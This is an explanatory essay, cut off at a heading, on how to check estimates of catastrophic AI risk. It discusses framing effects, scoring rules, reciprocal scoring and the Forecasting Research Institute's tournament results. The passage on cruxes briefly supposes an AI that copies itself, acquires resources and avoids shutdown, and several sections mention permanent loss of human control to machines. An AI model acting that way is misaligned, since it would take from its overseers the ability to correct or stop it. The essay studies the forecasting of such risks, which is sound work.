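# Checking estimates of catastrophic AI risk when the answer depends on how the risk is framed

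## What an estimate of catastrophic AI risk says, and what checking it would mean

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is someone's probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause mass death, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters all publish such estimates, which journalists often group under the shorthand P(doom), for "probability of doom". The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess risks of this kind, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that both laws leave the method largely undefined.

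Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all* in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates may not all answer the same question. Only Amodei's is tied to an event, a "catastrophic outcome", and that term is vague. According to Axios, some people who speak of doom mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

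Even when people define the catastrophe they mean, similar figures can refer to very different events. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, which the L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reports as the chance of human extinction within the next decade. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also means extinction. He told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means the last human drawing the last breath, and that he thinks this is the most likely outcome. The research group AI Impacts reported a median answer of 10% in a survey of AI researchers in December 2024. But according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey question covered extinction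 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no ten-year limit. A researcher could give AI Impacts 10% and still think Hubinger's figure is far too high. Other definitions are wider still. The bad outcomes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* include very low self-reported well-being among people who are still alive.

### The parts of a complete estimate

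Engineers faced this difficulty long before it came up for AI. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same value to a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and to one certain death. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst end gives a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of harm at least that great. In these terms, P(doom) is one point on someone's curve, and often nobody has specified what level of damage it refers to.

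For AI, the three questions need more detail. A complete estimate specifies the event, the time span, and how many deaths, how much financial loss or what loss of control is enough to count. It also states the conditions assumed, since safeguards change the answer. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with an ocean crossing, which has the same hazard but less risk on the *Queen Elizabeth* than in a rowboat. MIT FutureTech, a research group that surveyed experts on AI risks, defined one scenario in which governments and organisations add no further AI-specific protections and another in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

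Kaplan and Garrick treat the probability in a risk estimate as a degree of confidence and use a lottery to set the scale. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. This definition doesn't require supposing that history will run many times.

The last part of an estimate is the evidence behind the number. A man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters, while the people who put it there see a great deal. Both judgements may be reasonable given what each party knows, so a probability stated without its evidence gives a checker very little to examine.

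Few published estimates have all of this. Among the better specified are those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of May and June 2026. The institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over a tenth of the world's population within a span of five years. It asked separately for a world of slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

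| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same survey included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The same panel therefore produced figures from 0.08% to 62% in one survey, possibly without anyone changing their mind. There is also no standard threshold for the smaller event. SB 53 uses more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same number of deaths but a hundredth of the money.

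### Three things called framing

People who complain that an estimate depends on how someone framed the risk may have any of three things in mind.

One way framings of a risk can differ is in their wording. "A 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100" and "a 98% chance that it does not" express the same estimate.

Another is specification. "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100" and "AI kills everyone by 2100" describe different events.

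The remaining choice is which scenario to examine. An assessor may, for example, study an engineered pandemic but not a collapse of the power grid.

A wording effect looks like an error because the two wordings are true in exactly the same futures. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% under one wording and 10% under the other. If she acts on both numbers, she will pay 10 pence for a ticket that is worth £1 if the catastrophe happens, and sell the same ticket for 2 pence. She loses 8 pence whether or not it happens. She has to change at least one of her numbers, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

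By contrast, when a question is changed to specify a different outcome, an estimate that stays the same needs explaining. Everyone dying is one of the ways more than a tenth of people can die, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. The Irish Times article *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the probability of everyone dying by the end of the century at 0.38%, and of more than a tenth dying at 2.1%.

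In practice, a report can change what an estimate covers while seeming only to reword it. Hubinger's 10% was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times article gives the period as "this decade", and The Irish Times gives it as "by 2030", apparently because it combined Hubinger's number with his colleague Jacob Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by September 2036 would mean only about 4% by the middle of 2030.

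The choice of scenario is harder to classify. An assessor who studies one pathway to disaster can correctly report the result as the risk from that pathway, but if she reports it as the total risk, she has very probably understated it, since the total includes every pathway she left out. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current methods give lower bounds for this reason. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a scenario called "other" to the list, with its own probability. This makes the list logically complete, but someone still has to estimate the probability of scenarios nobody has thought of.

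### Testing an estimate against outcomes

Validation means testing whether an estimate deserves belief. The most direct way is to compare forecasts with what happens. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made this practical for political and economic forecasts by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline.

With enough resolved forecasts, a checker can measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

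A scoring rule is a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerated and said 90%, her expected score would worsen to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The rule is called proper because no other answer has a better expected score than the probability she believes.

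None of this works directly for extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and survival is very weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 10%, another gives it 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster gives survival a probability of 90% and the second gives it 99.9%. If humanity survives the ten years to 2036, the observer should raise her probability that the second forecaster is right from 50% to only about 53%.

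Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the extinction forecasts in Scripps News because scientific claims have to be open to disproof. She is right that a single forecast of 10% can't be disproved, since it is consistent with either outcome, but the same is true of a single forecast of a 10% chance of rain. Outcomes can discredit a long record of forecasts, and there is no such record for extinction.

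Estimates of catastrophes that leave survivors are, in principle, slightly easier to check. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers have no such records, because the disasters in question have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for better data would defeat the models' purpose, which is to help people avoid the events that would test them. If a government acts on a high estimate and no disaster follows, nobody can tell from that outcome alone whether the estimate was wrong or the action prevented a disaster.

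### Indirect tests

What remains is a handful of indirect tests. Each can expose some faults in an estimate and none can show that it is right.

The easiest check is for coherence, or whether a person's numbers fit together. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2050, and catastrophe from AI cannot be more likely than catastrophe from any cause. The expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute pass both checks. For the second, the medians are 10% for AI and 15% for all causes by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Sensitivity analysis is a similar check for a risk model, in which the modeller varies each input across its plausible range and sees how much the total changes. If the total changes a lot, the final figure depends mostly on the least certain input. Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong, since a forecaster can divide every probability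 by a hundred without changing their order.

Forecasts on short-run questions can be checked against outcomes. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses, which may carry information about the larger ones. But a forecaster who is good on fraud losses is not necessarily good on extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow this gap by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, to find nearer-term questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. There is some evidence that forecasting skill transfers poorly between types of question. Astral Codex Ten's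 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), the form many estimates of catastrophic risk take, than on ordinary ones.

A checker can also compare methods. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions give similar figures, and that differences between the figures point to the assumptions that matter most. They add that two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but still identify the same one of three precautions as the most helpful, which is enough for some decisions.

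In backtesting, the checker applies a method to past cases, using only the information available at the time. AI forecasters suit this unusually well because their owners can give them snapshots of old data and rerun them on questions whose answers are now known, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. Human forecasters can't be rerun this way because they can't forget what they have since learned. But a backtest needs past cases with reliable records, and even for cyberattacks the workshop participants found that sources vary widely in the damage they report. There is no past AI catastrophe to test against, so a backtest can check the forecaster's general skill but gives only indirect evidence about the forecast itself.

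Outside review depends more on judgment than the other tests do. Someone who did not produce the estimate examines its assumptions, its data and the scenarios it omits. A reviewer can check just one part. A biologist, for example, can examine the step from designing a pathogen to producing it and leave the rest of the risk model to people who know those parts better.

### Four kinds of independence

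Comparison and outside review are useful only to the extent that they are independent of the estimate, meaning that they could have produced a different result. Independence can come from using different people, a different method, different evidence, or people with different interests, and a check can easily have one of these without the others.

Averaging estimates does not remove an error they all share. Suppose that n estimates each have an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ = 0, averaging a hundred estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth, but if ρ = 0.5, averaging even a million leaves just over half of it.

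The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI forecasters, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. This is in line with the 1% and 5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The estimators are different, but the AI forecasters read the news, including news about what experts think, and Tetlock has worked on both the Outlook and the institute's studies. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Jackson and colleagues also worry about using language models to stand in for experts on AI risk, because the models come from the same technology as the AI they are assessing, so a fault in one may well be a fault in the other.

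Even a competent, honest company that sells an AI system has reasons to find it safe, and it may also have reasons to make the system sound formidable. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suggested to The Irish Times that for some people alarming forecasts are at least partly a marketing strategy. An outside reviewer with no stake in the answer removes this conflict of interest, but she adds no new evidence if all she has to read is the company's own test results.

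## The view that forecasters can measure the risk

Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, think that people can usefully put numbers on catastrophic AI risk even though nobody can score those numbers yet. At a conference in June 2026, Tetlock complained that experts who aren't asked for a number use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Two experts who use the phrase may disagree widely without noticing, and neither will ever have to admit a mistake. Tetlock thinks that prominent experts have little incentive to be clearer, because giving an explicit number can at best leave them tied with their rivals and may lose them status.

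In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger also argues that policymakers already rely on forecasts, whether or not anyone writes them down. Holding a congressional hearing on AI risk implies that the risk is big enough to matter, but participants seldom say how big they think it is. Published probabilities give them something specific to disagree with. Karger compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly asked for expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, so the published figures may be too high or too low.

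Numerical estimates can also show where a disagreement matters. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is worth it if it brings engineered pandemics sooner. He took his risk figures from a tournament that FRI ran in 2022, and considered them the best feasible estimates. For pandemics that don't end civilisation, superforecasters and experts both gave figures low enough that the benefits of faster science outweighed the harm. For extinction, the experts' annual figure was about 140 times the superforecasters', and the answer depended on which group he believed and how much he valued the far future. He could not have found this out if both groups had only called the danger serious.

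A common objection is that forecasters' accuracy falls to chance over long periods. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that forecasters may not be able to predict very far ahead. They expect most of the benefit to come from people who revise their short-run forecasts well, in time for governments to respond. This argument supports forecasts for 2030 much more strongly than forecasts for 2100. (Whether anyone can measure skill on events this rare is a separate dispute.) For the later dates, they propose "silver-standard" measures, which grade people on how well they predict one another's judgments. They would accept such a measure only after seeing statistical evidence that it works, for instance that it predicts real outcomes.

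### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but her table counts answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered the AI risk questions as AI specialists.

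FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Clancy describes the four stages of the forecasting. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had written and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

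FRI promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about later years, it used a method called reciprocal scoring.

The median forecasts for AI were these:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
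| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

FRI used the same death thresholds for other dangers, so readers can rank AI against them, but the ranking depends on the threshold. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

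The experts' median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI. Karger himself, speaking from memory to Rodriguez, gave them as the tournament's figures for extinction from AI.

The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes together. This may not be a mistake, since FRI asked about the total separately, some forecasters may have had other dangers in mind, and medians of different questions need not add up even if each forecaster's answers are consistent. Still, a reader who adds up the parts will get a different total from one who looks it up.

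The two groups' disagreement mattered less when FRI asked them how to allocate resources. Given a hypothetical extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups assigned more to AI than to any other danger. Superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear risk, only when asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of the dangers. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have thought AI risk was underfunded at current spending levels.

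### How reciprocal scoring works

No scoring rule can grade a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organiser pays her more the smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median.

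People might coordinate on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by switching, because whoever switches forfeits the prize. The prize alone therefore gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer.

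Two assumptions rule out the lazy outcomes. Bob and Charlie have to know that at least one participant always works hard, and everyone has to believe that people who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob can then win only by giving the answer that Anna will reach by working hard, and the surest way to find that answer is to do the work himself.

The paper also has a more general model. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's answer and f̄ the average answer. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the average, with weight π, which the organiser can raise by offering a bigger prize. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her payoff is −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)². Her best answer is the weighted average

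f = (α·E[θ] + π·E[f̄]) / (α + π),

where E[θ] and E[f̄] are what she expects the truth and the average to be, given what she has found out. If she assumes that the others' information is as unbiased as her own, she expects both to equal her own best estimate, and so she reports it.

She no longer does so if she thinks the others are biased. Suppose she believes a risk is 1%, expects the others to average 5%, and puts three times as much weight on the prize as on the truth. Her best answer is then (1 + 3 × 5)/4, or 4%. Karger and colleagues propose to prevent this by recruiting people with such good records that nobody has reason to expect bias. That is plausible for the questions on which those people earned their records, but much less so for AI risk, where each camp suspects that the other is badly wrong.

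The method also cannot detect an error that all the forecasters unknowingly share, because they will still report honestly, agree closely and win their prizes.

Other problems have practical remedies. A forecaster might leave out a fact from an untranslated article because the other team won't have seen it, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams might also agree on their answers beforehand. The organiser can make this harder by keeping team membership anonymous.

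### Two tests of the method

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in June 2021 to see whether people forecast as well under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. They analysed answers from 1,284 online participants to ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. They told one group that the most accurate forecaster, by Brier score, would win $100. In the reciprocal scoring group, the same prize would go to whoever came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prize went to a random participant.

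On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 in the group with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but better than the control group. So people did about as well when they tried to predict the superforecasters' answers as when they tried to predict the truth. But the answers to these questions were less than four weeks away, and the 17 superforecasters were more accurate on them than everyone else. The experiment doesn't show how well reciprocal scoring works when the panel has no special insight.

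In the second test, the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters to estimate American COVID-19 deaths and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams worked separately in the summer of 2020 and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. It gave less support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked first among the single policies.

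The forecasters clearly underestimated the number of deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,212 for all of 2021, when about 317,000 had died by the end of September. Agreement between the teams therefore didn't guarantee that their estimates were accurate, even for an outcome a few months away with daily data. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always given their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

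### Predicting other people and predicting risk

FRI changed the method for its tournament by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants therefore had no need to adjust their own forecasts towards what others think. But the reciprocal score then depended on the predictions about others, so it gave participants a reason to think hard without directly rewarding their own forecasts.

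FRI calls skill at this task intersubjective accuracy. In both groups, people with more of this skill gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, but the median among the five experts with scores in the top fifth was 0.24%. The median for all superforecasters was 0.38%, and for the top 16 it was 0.088%.

The superforecasters scored higher at predicting others, but this may not show that they have better judgment or that their lower estimates are more credible. The comparison included only five experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have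 already known one another's opinions.

The scoring method may also favour people with low estimates. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. If the score uses distance in percentage points, as in the 2021 paper, someone who guesses 0% misses by 0.38 points, while someone who guesses 5% misses by 4.62. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. If forecasters make that assumption, a person who believes the risk is tiny will score well without understanding how the others think, and a person who believes it is 20% will score badly.

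### Why the two sides did not converge

The organisers had hoped that participants would persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, despite the money on offer for persuading others. Some participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads, and one of them often waited more than a week for feedback and had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

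*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, suggests a less flattering explanation for the stalemate. If participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, months of discussion should have changed their minds. The stalemate is easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

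This pattern fits their explanation, but it fits others too. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses people, and very dangerous afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. She could do so without deceiving herself. She is wrong about other people's opinions, but that tells us little about AI. And since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, a complacent forecaster is as safe from embarrassment as an alarmist one.

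In April and May 2023, FRI looked more directly for the causes of the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a world in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

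Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants had not engaged properly or did not understand their opponents. FRI found moderate evidence against this, because the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

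Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1% and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise amounts to less than a hundredth of a point, so the sceptics had little reason to expect that the answer would make them more worried. For the pair of participants FRI used as its benchmark, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average.

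FRI found more support for the other two explanations, that the groups had different long-run expectations and different general views of the world. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

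When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included a wider range of bad outcomes, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The gap between the groups shrank from more than a hundredfold to a third. FRI lengthened the period and widened the outcomes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, anyone who knew only the figures for 2100 would think the sceptics expected AI to turn out fine. Some sceptics had said that even a 1% risk was high.

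The project also found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI favors the interpretation that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. This reliance on peers also means that the 22 estimates were less independent than they look.

### What happened to the forecasts for the near term

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose estimates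 of extinction risk in a separate survey had depended enormously on whether FRI asked for percentages or for odds of "1 in X".

AI did better than either group expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its researchers list the probabilities that each group had given to four results that then occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
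| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If we treated them as independent and multiplied the four ratios between the groups' probabilities, the figure would be about 65 to 1. The lower ratio is some evidence for the experts' view, but people who started with very different estimates would still disagree.

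The experts had no such advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. One could reasonably suspect that specialists tend to expect too much of their own field, and that progress in AI happened to meet their expectations.

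Even if superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive too late, correcting this error might not raise their estimates of risk to the experts' level. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour or would transform the economy as deeply, had arrived by 2070. Under this assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By these figures, a superforecaster who became certain of early arrival would still give a lower estimate than the experts gave without the assumption.

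Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm. FRI's researchers explain that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This seriously limits what such a test can show about catastrophes, because an algorithm that assumes no change gives extinction a probability of zero and has been right every year so far.

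### The missing link between short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI had hoped to use the resolved questions to find out whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. But the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to give high or low estimates of extinction, that would have been some evidence for those estimates.

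This result rules out a quick dismissal of either side. People who gave alarming figures were not noticeably worse forecasters in general, so nobody can attribute their estimates to incompetence. The superforecasters were not more accurate in this tournament, so their record in it is no reason to prefer their low figures.

It also weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring. The best predictors of other people's opinions gave lower estimates of risk, but the best predictors of events did not. If both abilities came from the same good judgment, we might have expected both groups to give lower estimates, though this doesn't have to happen, since two things can each be related to a third without being related to each other. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted evidence that such measures are credible, and we don't yet have it for forecasts about 2100.

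The result does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting. Showing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, and nobody knows how accurate anyone's forecasts about 2100 are. A real connection could also be hard to detect in these data because there were only 38 questions, on subjects from carbon capture to nuclear weapons, and FRI had selected participants for skill or expertise. When everyone in a sample is fairly skilled, skill varies less and its correlations with other things tend to shrink, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

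More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts since the tournament

FRI's more recent work relies less on waiting for distant dates. Its 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk asked for forecasts conditional on AI reaching a stated level of ability, and AI reached that level soon afterwards. Once that happens, a forecaster's conditional estimate becomes her estimate of the actual danger, unless she has learned something else in the meantime. Anyone can also check whether she expected AI to reach that level so soon. But her estimate of the danger remains almost as hard to test as before.

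FRI has also built an expert panel, which it surveyed in 2025 and 2026. This is closer to the inflation surveys in Karger's comparison, since FRI can ask the same people the same questions again. In 2026, the panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress. The tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe, and its AI experts gave 12% without any assumption about the speed of progress.

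This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried despite AI advancing faster than they expected. The tournament's experts were a different and smaller sample, many of them had ties to the effective altruism movement, and they gave their estimates without first imagining a particular pace of progress. A change in the panel's own answers to the same question would be much better evidence.

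## The view that the risk has to be modelled step by step

A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 may be able to list her reasons without knowing how much of the 10% depends on each. Risk modellers think this makes a single number almost impossible to inspect. They want forecasters to list the events that would lead to the harm and put a number on each, so that specialists can check the steps they know about.

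*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for step-by-step modelling on behalf of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's procedure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapts the step-by-step method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. Jackson and colleagues take a similar view in a paper that draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto also co-wrote that paper, so the agreement between these groups counts for less than separate endorsements would.

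AI companies mostly test what their systems can do and promise extra precautions once a system passes some level of ability. The modellers object that an ability is only a source of risk. A system that writes excellent malicious software may add little danger if attackers already have good software and are held back by something else. Wisakanto and colleagues add that assessors often don't write down their assumptions, so when one turns out to be false, nobody can tell which conclusions to withdraw.

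Murray and colleagues, like Tetlock, think that numbers are easier to prove wrong than vague words. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses from cybercrime and recorded losses barely move, its owners have to explain why. Regulators can also compare a number with a limit. For example, the American aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues concede that people tend to trust precise figures too much, and they don't claim that an estimate is more accurate just because it is quantitative.

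### Trees and networks

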